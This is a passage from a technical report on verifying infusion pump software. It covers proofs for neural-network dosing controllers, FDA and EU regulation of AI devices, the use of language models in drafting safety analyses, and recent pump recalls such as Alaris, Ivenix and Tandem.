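Other industries provide stronger evidence for using mathematical proof to check software. The developers of the software for the driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro replaced unit testing with proof, and they report no faults since the line opened in 1998. For a system that advises crews when a helicopter can land on a warship, engineers carried out about 9,000 proofs on the code and found that proof caught faults more efficiently than the testing done alongside it. Canada's nuclear regulator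 accepted proof as part of the case for the software that shuts down the Darlington reactors. These projects had stable requirements and specialist teams, which a company that updates its pump every year may lack.

The proposal cites research on PCA pumps, insulin pumps and medical device user interfaces but names no device that a regulator cleared on the basis of a proof, although such an example would have helped its case. This omission is only weak evidence that no such device exists, because many regulatory documents are not public. The FDA publishes a summary of a cleared device, not the full application. The EU requires public summaries only for implants and Class III devices, so an opioid pump's technical file stays private. The closest known case is NIDUS, a dialysis machine for babies, whose regulatory documents include a formal analysis. It still had no CE mark in 2023.

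Without a rule like DO-333, a proof adds to the work of testing. If a company needs 500 hours to test the units of its bolus software and 400 to prove them, doing both takes 900. It might still do both to avoid a recall. A supplement to IEC 62304 that stated which unit tests a sound proof could replace, and which hardware tests were still required, would save the company the 500 hours and give reviewers a fixed list of things to check.

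## Devices that contain AI and safety analyses written with AI

The methods described so far assume that someone decided what the software should do before a programmer wrote it. Some newer dosing functions are instead neural networks that learned from examples, with no written rules. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) presents one for the antibiotic vancomycin. It reads the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose every 12 hours. The network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and 9,089 adjustable parameters, none of which corresponds to a requirement such as "never exceed the safe concentration".

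### Why a learned dosing function is hard to check

Traceability analysis, which links each requirement to the code that fulfils it, fails for a neural network because every requirement depends on all the learned weights at once. Code coverage is also a poor measure of how thoroughly the network has been tested, because the same few lines of arithmetic run for every patient and a single test can exercise nearly all the code.

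The training data determine how a neural network behaves. Sirman and colleagues simulated 50 patients for 24 days under a rule-based controller, which gave about 2,400 examples, and trained the network to imitate it. The patients weighed between 50 and 100 kg. The network still returns a dose for someone who weighs 120 kg, even though no one chose that dose. Retraining after sale can change all 9,089 of the network's parameters, so a reviewer cannot review only the part that changed.

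### Proving a limit for a neural network

Too much vancomycin can damage the kidneys, and too little may fail to cure the infection. Sirman and colleagues set out to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however long the treatment lasts. They used a one-compartment model of the body, like the one described earlier, with an added rate at which the body absorbs each dose. The concentration from a single dose rises to a peak and then falls. The network has to satisfy one condition at every concentration c up to the limit:

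c + peak(f(c)) ≤ C_safe

Here f(c) is the dose the network chooses and peak(D) is the highest concentration that a dose D produces on its own. The peak is proportional to the dose:

peak(D) = (D/V) × (ka/ke)^(−ke/(ka − ke))

V is the volume of the compartment, ka the absorption rate and ke the elimination rate. For an invented drug with V = 50 litres, ka = 1 per hour and ke = 0.1 per hour, each 100 mg adds at most 1.55 mg per litre to the concentration. If the limit is 20 mg per litre and the patient is at 8 mg per litre, the network may give up to about 775 mg.

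The condition covers unlimited time because the doses are spaced so that each peaks before the next arrives. When a new dose arrives, the drug left from earlier doses can only decline, and the new dose adds at most its own peak. The total therefore stays under the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

The researchers proved this argument in Rocq, a theorem prover, and checked the condition on the network with the solver Marabou. A language called Vehicle passes the same specification to both programs. Each hidden unit in the network either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once Marabou fixes which units pass their input on, the network reduces to a linear formula that the solver can check exactly. The 192 units have 2^192 on-off patterns, about 6 × 10^57, so the solver has to rule out large groups of them at once.

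Other tools track the network and the patient together, step by step, and their approximation errors accumulate. If each five-minute step widened the predicted range by 1%, the range would be more than 17 times too wide after a day. Splitting the problem avoids this accumulation. If the network is retrained, only the solver has to be run again, because the Rocq proof holds for any network that meets the condition.

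### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem allows any starting concentration up to the limit, but the total it bounds includes only the doses the controller gave. Drug already in the body affects the choice of the first dose but isn't counted in the total. This omission is probably easy to fix because the condition on the network does count all the drug present. A corrected theorem should follow if the controller reads the true concentration and the starting level is already falling.

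Sirman and colleagues also describe their sum of doses as an overestimate, reasoning that the body clears a drug faster at higher concentrations. The formula for each dose in their model already includes that effect, so the sum is exact and provides no extra safety margin. Their text also swaps the two cases for rounding the exponential terms, although the published code has them right. A proof checker would not detect either mistake because both are in the prose.

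The patient's constants matter more. If the patient in the example has a volume of distribution of 40 litres instead of 50, the permitted 775 mg takes the concentration to about 21 mg/L, over the limit, even allowing for the decline of the earlier drug. The researchers can rerun the check with different constants, but someone has to know the patient's values. Their model also describes a drug taken by mouth, whereas hospitals give vancomycin through a vein for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it.

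The theorem rules out only overdose, so a network that gave almost no drug would also satisfy it. The researchers built their network to demonstrate the method, so they did not evaluate how well it treats patients. Rocq also accepts the solver's answer without a certificate to check, so a bug in the solver could invalidate the result.

### Limiting the network instead

The alternative is to leave the network unverified and restrict what it can do. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes an insulin system built this way. Every five minutes, a neural network and a much simpler formula each calculate a dose. The network predicts meals and gives insulin early, while the formula responds only to the current glucose reading and the insulin still active in the body. The system uses the network's dose unless the insulin the network has given over the past three hours exceeds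 what the formula would have given by more than three hours' worth of background insulin.

For a person who needs one unit an hour, the allowance is three units. If the network has already used 2.6 units and its next dose is one unit above the formula's, the limit allows only 0.4 units of that excess.

The researchers argue that all correct controllers give the same total amount of insulin over a long enough period and differ only in timing, so the extra insulin is just given early. If the predicted meal never comes, the glucose that the body releases anyway uses up the extra insulin over the next three hours. They accept that glucose could still fall too low in the worst case.

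Only the formula and the limit have to be correct. The researchers wrote the dosing function in 25 lines of code and proved it. The equivalent function in the open-source OpenAPS has 1,192 lines, 63 inputs and settings, and 90 branches. The limit applies to any network, even a malicious one, so users can replace the network without a new proof.

However, insulin given more than three hours ago no longer counts toward the allowance, so a faulty network could keep adding a unit an hour indefinitely. The formula would cut its own dose in response, but it cannot go below zero or remove insulin already delivered. Both programs also read the same glucose sensor, which Venugopalan and colleagues assume has not been tampered with. A separate check compares the body's response with the calculated one, and a mismatch can reveal a serious failure.

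Seven people used the system. The network controlled glucose better than the formula alone in simulation and for one person's daily dosing. A sample of seven can show that the system is usable, but it provides little evidence about rare harm.

Neither study completes the safety argument for a product. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) is an early attempt to structure such an argument, which would need claims about the training data and the patients those data represent, as well as the proof or the limit.

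### Updating the algorithm after sale

A manufacturer will want to retrain such a network as data arrive from users. In August 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI, the advance plans for foreseeable changes described in the previous section. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely impact. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the version that this one replaced, gives the names of the three parts. For an imagined insulin pump with a meal-predicting network, they might contain:

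| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the network once a year on data from adult users; the inputs and the limit on extra insulin stay the same |
| Modification protocol | Test on 300 adults from five clinics whose data played no part in training; release only if time below 70 mg/dL rises by at most 0.5 percentage points, overall and among adults who need little insulin |
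| Impact assessment | Better control after meals; risk of overdose in adults who need little insulin, reduced by the separate test and the limit |

Suppose the first retrained version cuts the time below 70 mg/dL from 2.0% to 1.8% overall, but raises it from 2.5% to 3.4% among adults who need little insulin. The update passes the protocol's other tests but fails the separate test for this group, so the company cannot release it under the plan.

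The company might also want to offer the pump to children or allow four hours of extra insulin. Neither change is in the plan, so the ordinary rules on new applications apply. The law firm King & Spalding wrote about the 2024 version that a company that makes a planned change without following its protocol should consider that it may need a new submission.

The imagined protocol has a flaw if it compares each version with the one before. Four updates that each add 0.5 percentage points would all pass, but together they would raise the time below 70 from 2% to 4%. The American Diabetes Association recommends less than 4%, according to Venugopalan and colleagues. The company should therefore compare every update with the version that the FDA originally authorised. The agency applies a similar rule in the 2024 version, where a competitor that uses the pump as a predicate must compare its device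 with the pump as it was before any changes under the plan.

The 2024 version also covers software that updates itself. If every pump retrained its network on its wearer's data, five clinics could not test each version. The protocol would have to rely on automated checks, such as a solver's check of the network or a fixed limit on its output.

### The FDA's plans for AI devices

The change control guidance covers updates, while the FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) covers the original application. The draft addresses risk assessment, data management, model development and validation, performance monitoring after sale, and cybersecurity. It allows an AI device to be substantially equivalent to one without AI if it meets the usual conditions. A neural-network insulin controller could in principle rely on a conventional one as its predicate,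 but its maker would have to explain why learned behaviour raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness.

The draft is not binding. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that it was a lower priority for the FDA a year ago. In October 2026 the agency moved it to its top-priority list for completion over the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The list also includes a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

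Generative AI produces new text, images or other content, and its answer to the same question can vary. The FDA published a discussion paper on it in August 2026 and invited comments until 19 October. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes two scales for judging risk. One is the harm that a wrong output could cause. The other is how much the software does by itself. A PCA pump could have software at each of its four levels:

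| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | Summarises the night's infusion log |
| Directs action | Recommends a smaller bolus |
| Acts under a professional's supervision | Reduces the bolus while a nurse monitors it |
| Acts autonomously | Reduces the bolus with nobody supervising |

Lenz compares the scales to severity and probability in ISO 14971, since less supervision makes harm from a wrong output more likely. Supervision is only a rough guide to probability, though, because a nurse who accepts every recommendation without checking it adds little protection.

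For review before sale, the FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach, modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. The software would first be tested on benchmarks of clinical knowledge and safety behaviour. The results would then be confirmed with real clinical material, for example by running the software alongside normal care without acting on its output. After sale, the manufacturer might have to repeat the benchmarks. The law firm Katten adds that monitoring may also have to cover the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which the device is built and which another company may supply.

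Examinations work for doctors partly because people who answer many questions correctly rarely make absurd mistakes on similar ones. This is less certain for software. Software that answers 3,000 benchmark cases without an error could still have a true error rate of about one in 1,000. A pump that used it every five minutes would make about 105,000 decisions a year, about 100 of which could be wrong. A benchmark can support a claim about typical performance, but a dosing device would still need a separate limit on each dose.

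Lenz mainly criticizes the paper for not explaining how a manufacturer should write the design requirements from which acceptance criteria follow. She argues that this question should come before any discussion of risk and testing. She also doubts that the FDA will readily accept more uncertainty before sale in return for monitoring afterwards, because it has been reluctant to do so in the past. The FDA states on its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the text is neither guidance nor a change of policy.

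### The EU AI Act

The EU regulates AI in medical devices through its AI Act and its device rules. The International Bar Association explains that the Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if an outside body, called a notified body, must assess it before sale. An opioid pump needs this assessment, so a neural network that sets its dose would be high-risk.

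*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to exclude AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency from the term "safety component", unless its failure would endanger health. Software that detects air in the line would be a safety component, but software that arranges old infusion records for display probably would not.

The amendment also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. These duties include meeting quality criteria for training and test data, keeping technical documentation and running a quality management system. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in the device rules, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part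 of it. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify which AI Act duties can be limited because product law, including the device rules, already gives equal protection.

By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI had appeared, the one on quality management, so manufacturers lack agreed technical criteria for most of the duties. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, warns that its members may need a new designation under the AI Act and that the extra year may not be long enough. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission's December 2025 proposal to simplify the device rules would make those rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent.

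### Safety analyses written with AI

Engineers can also use AI to write the safety analysis of an ordinary pump. A language model can draft a hazard table, a formal requirement or an assurance argument in minutes. How far a manufacturer can rely on the draft depends on what would reveal a mistake in it:

| Draft | What can reveal a mistake | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A proof checker | A proof of the wrong statement |
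| Formal requirement | Counterexamples, replayed scenarios | A formula that covers too few cases |
| Hazard list | Recall records, a second team's list | A hazard missing from all of them |
| Assurance argument | An independent reviewer, checked templates | A false premise or a missing claim |

Writing proofs is the safest use of AI in safety analysis, because a proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. AI systems now produce very large computer-checked proofs. Sirman and colleagues say the time needed to train a network, find a suitable condition and prove it is a barrier to industrial use. AI could do much of the proving and could propose conditions, because Rocq would reject any that did not imply the theorem. It could also attempt to prove the 61 statements about the NIDUS dialysis software that the team's tool did not prove automatically.

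The generic PCA pump gives a rough idea of how many more requirements could be proved if proofs took less work. Kim and colleagues proved 20 of its 97 requirements and found 23 too vague to formalise. If AI made it practical to build more detailed models and analyse the finished code, the total proved could rise to at most 74. A language model could replace a vague phrase such as "a clear indication" with a precise one, but someone would have to decide whether nurses would notice the indication it describes.

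A requirement that looks precise can still leave a clinical choice open. One rule on the FDA's list is that the pump should give no normal bolus while it is alarming. A language model might formalise this as "no bolus starts while an alarm is active". That formula allows a bolus that is already running to continue, and a prover could verify a pump that behaves this way. Whether the bolus should continue depends on the alarm, because air in the line makes it necessary to stop but a low battery may not.

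Engineers can expose such choices by obtaining two formulas independently and having a solver search for a case in which they differ. If the second formula is "no bolus runs while an alarm is active", the solver might return a case in which an alarm begins ten seconds into a 30-second bolus. A clinician can judge that case without reading either formula. The method misses mistakes that appear in both formulas, and these are more likely if the same language model wrote both.

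Hazard lists are harder to test. A language model may have learned the answers to a test based on Gao and colleagues' 70 Class I recalls, because the recall notices and the FDA's hazard tables are public. A fairer test would use recalls that happened after the model's training ended and give the model and a team of engineers the same pump description. It should report the hazards each side missed and the false ones each side added. Reviewing a 300-row list at five minutes a row takes 25 hours, and a tired reviewer may accept a control that does not work.

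The danger of using a language model to write an assurance case is that the argument may be fluent even though nobody has examined the claim it supports. Jee and colleagues' pacemaker case had no claim about pacing too fast, and better prose would have made that omission harder to notice. A language model may be more useful for challenging an assurance case than for writing one. Engineers could ask it how each claim could be false and investigate the answers, which would also counter the confirmation bias that Leveson criticises. Investigating false objections would take time but would not make the pump less safe.

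Measurements of the device, its users and the patient are still necessary. In the vancomycin example, a solver can recheck the network for a volume of 40 litres, but clinicians need blood samples to find out whether this patient's volume is 40 litres or 50.

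## Pump safety in use since 2010

The public record is not enough to tell whether pumps have harmed fewer patients since the FDA's 2010 initiative, which is the obvious test of that initiative. Most of the counts in the record measure how much companies report and recall, which is only loosely related to harm. Individual recall notices are more informative, since many describe a fault in enough detail to judge which method might have found it.

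### Reports and recalls

The FDA received about 56,000 reports on all infusion pumps in the five years to 2009. The FDA's *TPLC* database (Total Product Life Cycle) has almost as many, 53,488, for general-purpose pumps in 2025 alone. Separate pages cover PCA pumps and insulin pumps linked to a glucose sensor:

| Year | General-purpose pumps | PCA pumps | Sensor-linked insulin pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
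| 2021 | 199,342 | 3,776 | 50,917 |
| 2022 | 888,020 | 6,443 | 77,938 |
| 2023 | 165,838 | 3,984 | 24,388 |
| 2024 | 57,730 | 4,559 | 17,602 |

The temporary fourfold rise in reports in 2022 does not reflect a fourfold rise in danger from the pumps. About half of the reports on general-purpose pumps since 2021 mention a crack. A company could have caused the spike by reporting old damage in bulk while servicing its pumps, but the database does not give the reason. About half of the reports record no clinical signs in the patient, and nearly all the rest contain too little information to tell. Cardiac arrest appears in 267 of the almost 1.4 million reports.

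The type of pump with the most reports is not necessarily the most dangerous. In *Insulin pumps have most reported problems in FDA database*, an Associated Press investigation, Mohr and Weiss (2018) found that insulin pumps and their parts had more reports of malfunction, injury and death than any other device. Manufacturers and experts told them that the pumps are safe. The pumps could be safe and still have the most reports if many people wear them all day and report their faults.

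Recall counts look worse than before 2010. The FDA's list for general-purpose pumps has 90 recalls posted between February 2021 and March 2026, 46 of them in Class I. From 2005 to 2009 there were 87 for all types of pump, 14 of them in Class I. The larger number of Class I recalls could mean worse pumps, stricter classification or companies that act sooner. The count also depends on what is treated as one recall. Chen (2026), in *FDA Infusion Pump Recalls*, a consultant's analysis of FDA data, counts 27 Class I pump events in 2020. *Sustained Reduction in Intravenous Pump Turnaround Time Using Lean Methodology* gives 10 pump recalls that year, out of 32 for all devices. One company's action can create several database records, which probably explains much of the gap.

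Estimates of how often software is to blame differ even more:

| What was counted | Total | Attributed to software |
|---|---|---|
| Class I recalls, 2001–2017, classified by Gao and colleagues | 70 | 17 (24%) |
| The same recalls, by the cause the FDA assigned | 70 | 7 (10%) |
| All recall records whose stated reason contains "software" (Chen) | 1,180 | 145 (12%) |
| Reports on general-purpose pumps since 2021 | 1.38 million | 6,422 (0.5%) |

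Chen concludes that software and alarm defects dominate pump recalls, but the words "software" and "alarm" appear in at most 23% of the records. Gao and colleagues found hardware failures in 45 of their 70 recalls. Among the 66 recalls that described a harm, the main harm was underdose in 36 and overdose in 18. Most of the dose properties proved for PCA pumps guard against overdose. That is the right priority for an opioid, but interrupted treatment is the more common danger across all pumps.

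### What a fair comparison would need

To measure safety, researchers would need the number of harmful failures per thousand infusions before and after a change, but neither reports nor recalls include the number of infusions. Gao and colleagues add that hospitals often tell the supplier about a defect without telling the regulator, and that reports omit a pump's age. There is also no control group, because the FDA's measures applied to every manufacturer at once.

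The FDA evaluated one measure, a pilot of safety assurance cases in 30 applications submitted between April 2010 and August 2012. It reported that manufacturers took longer to answer its questions but withdrew fewer applications, that more pumps gained clearance, and that its own review time did not change significantly. These results concern the review process, so they do not show whether pumps cleared with an assurance case were safer in use.

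Software updates offer a better opportunity for comparison because hospitals install them at different times. Researchers could compare alarms, stoppages and wrong doses during the same months on pumps of the same model running the old and new software. Pump logs already record much of the data they would need.

### The Alaris recall of 2020

The Alaris System is a modular hospital pump made by BD (Becton, Dickinson and Company), which acquired the product line in 2015. In February 2020, BD recalled the pump's software. The FDA's recall record, *Class 1 Device Recall BD Alaris System with Guardrails Suite MX* (2020), covers 870,070 units and lists five faults. *FDA: Class I recall of Alaris Infusion Pump System and Modules* (Mathias, 2020) reported 55 injuries and one death.

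The public record does not describe the code, so the right-hand column below is a judgement:

| Fault | Method most likely to find it |
|---|---|
| A system error stops staff from editing the settings | Static analysis, if a coding error caused it |
| A delayed infusion may run without the slow flow that keeps the vein open | Model checking, given a requirement for that flow |
| The low-battery alarm may fail and the infusion stop | Model checking, if the model includes the battery software |
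| Staff may miss the medium-priority alarm at the end of an infusion | Observation on wards |
| Staff may enter the wrong custom drug concentration | Usability testing and analysis of the entry screen |

The FDA assigned the whole recall to "device design", so a count by official cause would not include it under software.

BD told hospitals to keep the pumps plugged in and to use custom concentrations only when no entry in the drug library matched the label. In July 2021 it offered corrected software, version 12.1.2, but its return to full sales took longer. According to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2023), the agency received BD's application in April 2021 and cleared the pump in July 2023. BD (2023) then committed to correcting or replacing every Alaris device in the United States. Its letter to customers describes extensive usability testing of the new software, version 12.3,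 with nurses, pharmacists and technicians. Such tests are suited to the last two faults in the table.

Another recall from 2020 involved a fault better suited to model checking. According to an FDA notice quoted by IVTeam, a website on intravenous care, the Medfusion 3500 and 4000 syringe pumps could deliver too much or too little if someone interrupted a bolus, primed the pump (ran fluid through the tube to expel air) and then restarted the infusion. A model checker routinely tries sequences of ordinary steps like these, but it would have found the fault only if the model tracked the volume delivered and someone had written a property about it. The Pennsylvania group's 2011 model left out the volume calculation, so a check like theirs would probably have missed the fault.

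### Four corrections to one pump

In November 2025 Fresenius Kabi told customers about two software faults in its Ivenix pump, a large-volume hospital pump with a touchscreen. The FDA publicised the faults in February 2026. According to FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction*, the pump could overstate its remaining battery capacity and shut down without the usual warnings at 30, 15, 5 and 1 minutes. The second fault occurred when a user entered a rate that had two leading zeros, such as 0010, and exceeded the drug library's limits. Pressing "Back" or "OK" then froze the pump. The company had reported two serious injuries. The remedy was software version 5.10.2.

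According to FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction*, that version could report a false battery health, typically 69%, and set off an alarm that shuts the pump down within five minutes unless someone plugs it in. The earlier letter had told hospitals to replace both batteries in any pump with a battery health of 70% or below, so some may have replaced good ones. The company had reported no serious injuries or deaths from this fault by the end of April 2026.

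Two previous recalls, which the FDA announced in notices on version 5.9.1 and version 5.9.2, fit the same pattern:

| Letter to customers | Versions affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 5.9.1 and earlier | 5.9.2 |
| January 2025 | 5.9.2 and earlier | A later version |
| November 2025 | 5.10.1 and earlier | 5.10.2 |
| April 2026 | 5.10.2 | A further update, expected in July 2026 |

Masci and colleagues' analysis of number entry can find faults like the leading-zero one, because a prover covers every key sequence, including ones that few testers would try. The model would have to store the characters typed, since a model that stored only the value could not distinguish 0010 from 10 and would miss the fault. The pump froze only when the entry exceeded the drug library's limits, which shows why the FDA asks whether a safety control creates new hazards.

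A proof about the alarm logic would probably not have caught the battery faults, because it would show only that the warnings follow when the measured capacity falls, and the measurement itself was wrong. Tests with worn batteries are a more direct check. To catch the false reading in 5.10.2, the company would have had to repeat those tests on the new version and include batteries in good condition. Murphy and colleagues' method for tracing which evidence a change invalidates is meant for this situation, but it can flag only evidence the manufacturer already has.

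The same pump also had problems unrelated to software. According to a separate FDA notice from July 2026, dropping the pump could loosen a cable behind the touchscreen, making the screen register random touches or ignore real ones. The company had reported two serious injuries.

### Tubing that changed the dose

The most instructive recent case for formal methods is one that they could not have caught. BD sells many kinds of tubing for the Alaris pump, some with filters or valves that resist the flow. In 2025 it told hospitals that some of these sets performed worse than its manuals stated. FDA's *Update on Alert* gives both sets of figures. For tubing with a filter, the largest differences include:

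| Measure | Manual | New tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest flow at rates under 1 mL an hour | 8% too low | 12.5% too low |
| Largest excess in a first bolus under 1 mL | 49.8% | 102.4% |
| Longest wait for an alarm when the tube to the patient blocks, under 1 mL an hour | 59 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes |
| Surge of drug when a blockage clears | 0.3 mL | 0.9 mL |

If the tube blocks, a newborn receiving a drug at 0.5 mL an hour could miss almost 1 mL before the alarm sounds. When the blockage clears, 0.9 mL, nearly two hours' supply, could arrive at once.

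In 2026, BD found through continued testing that it had still overestimated the performance of some sets, according to *FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance* (2026), a report by the news site Newsroom America. In the 2025 notice, the most common deviations occurred at rates under 1 mL an hour and volumes up to 1 mL. The 2026 notice extended the volumes to 5 mL. Later in October, Cardinal Health corrected kits that contain the same tubing, as the site reported in *FDA Early Alert Issued After Cardinal Health Updates Instructions for Presource Packs* (2026). BD had reported no serious injuries or deaths by 19 August, but this is weak reassurance because the FDA warns that staff may not recognise the tubing as the cause of a change in a patient's condition.

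The software in these pumps could have commanded the correct rate throughout. A proof about the controller assumes that the motor and tubing deliver the commanded rate, and with this tubing they did not. Hazard analysis could have identified the risk, since the FDA's tables list incompatible tubing among the causes of harm. But only bench tests with each type of tubing, at the lowest rates and smallest doses, could have shown whether the pumps delivered accurately. An assurance case that cited tests with one standard tube would have appeared complete without this evidence.

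### An app that drained a pump

Tandem's t:slim X2 insulin pump connects to a phone app. In 2024 Tandem recalled version 2.7 of the iPhone app because it could crash repeatedly, with the phone restarting it each time. The repeated wireless connections drained the pump's battery, so the pump could shut down earlier than the wearer expected. The FDA classified the recall as Class I and reported 224 injuries and no deaths. Tandem released a new version of the app to fix the problem.

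The fault resembles the pacemaker loop that Jiang and colleagues studied, in which every part follows its own rules and the cycle causes the harm. A model of the pump alone would not contain the fault, but one that included the phone and the battery might have reproduced it. STPA might have led an analyst to ask about it, because the method involves examining every connection to the controller. A long test on real phones would probably have been cheaper.

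Proofs also cannot help when a pump runs the wrong program. According to Chen, Baxter recalled Spectrum pumps in 2025 because V8 software had been installed on V6 pumps and V6 software on V8 pumps, which made flow rates inaccurate. Each program could have been correct on the model Baxter wrote it for.

### Errors at the bedside

Most wrong infusions involve a working pump, so recalls for device faults do not account for them. Gao and colleagues cite a review by Keers and colleagues in which a median of 53% of intravenous doses contained an error, excluding timing errors, compared with 20% for all routes of administration. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* cites a study that found errors in 60% of infusions.

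These percentages need careful interpretation because an unlabelled tube counts as much as a tenfold overdose. The errors in the second study included incomplete labels, tubing without the right markings, unauthorised or expired drugs, missed doses, wrong rates, wrong doses, and infusions for which staff had not used the drug library. The library checks only rates and doses, so it does not prevent the other errors, and it offers no protection when staff bypass it. Hospitals with drug libraries can therefore have high error rates even when the libraries work as designed.

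Override rates are just as easy to misread. A nurse may override a soft limit because the patient needs an unusual dose or because the warning appears so often that nobody reads it. Suppose a pump gives 100 warnings and nurses override 90. If 88 of those 90 doses were right for the patient, the drug library interrupted staff 88 times, stopped up to ten errors and let two through. The log records the 90 overrides but not which two were errors, so researchers have to compare each override with the prescription and the patient's condition. That comparison would also show whether tighter limits would prevent more errors or only add warnings.

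### Formal methods in industry

The best-known formal analyses of pumps come from universities and the FDA. Manufacturers may use the same methods without publishing the results. Static analysis, which the FDA recommends for pump applications, is the method most clearly used in industry.

Developers have rarely explained publicly why they avoid formal methods. One exception is the team behind the Mechanical Ventilator Milano, which cited a lack of time and skills. Other likely reasons are that proofs add cost, because regulators do not let them replace a specified set of tests, and that frequent updates require repeated proofs. The Ivenix pump, for example, needed four corrections in under two years. Commercial pressure may also be a factor. Gao and colleagues suggest that some companies began selling pumps that were still in development, and name Hospira's Symbiq as an example.

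The pattern of recalls is another reason for caution about the return on investment in verification. If hardware causes more of the serious recalls than software does, as in Gao and colleagues' sample, a manufacturer could prove its entire controller correct and still face most of them. But a large software recall can also be expensive. BD could not fully resume Alaris sales for more than three years, and according to MedTech Dive, it paid a $175 million civil penalty to settle charges that it had misled investors about the pump's problems. That sum would pay for a great deal of verification, though by the judgement above, model checking would probably have addressed only two of the five faults in the 2020 recall.
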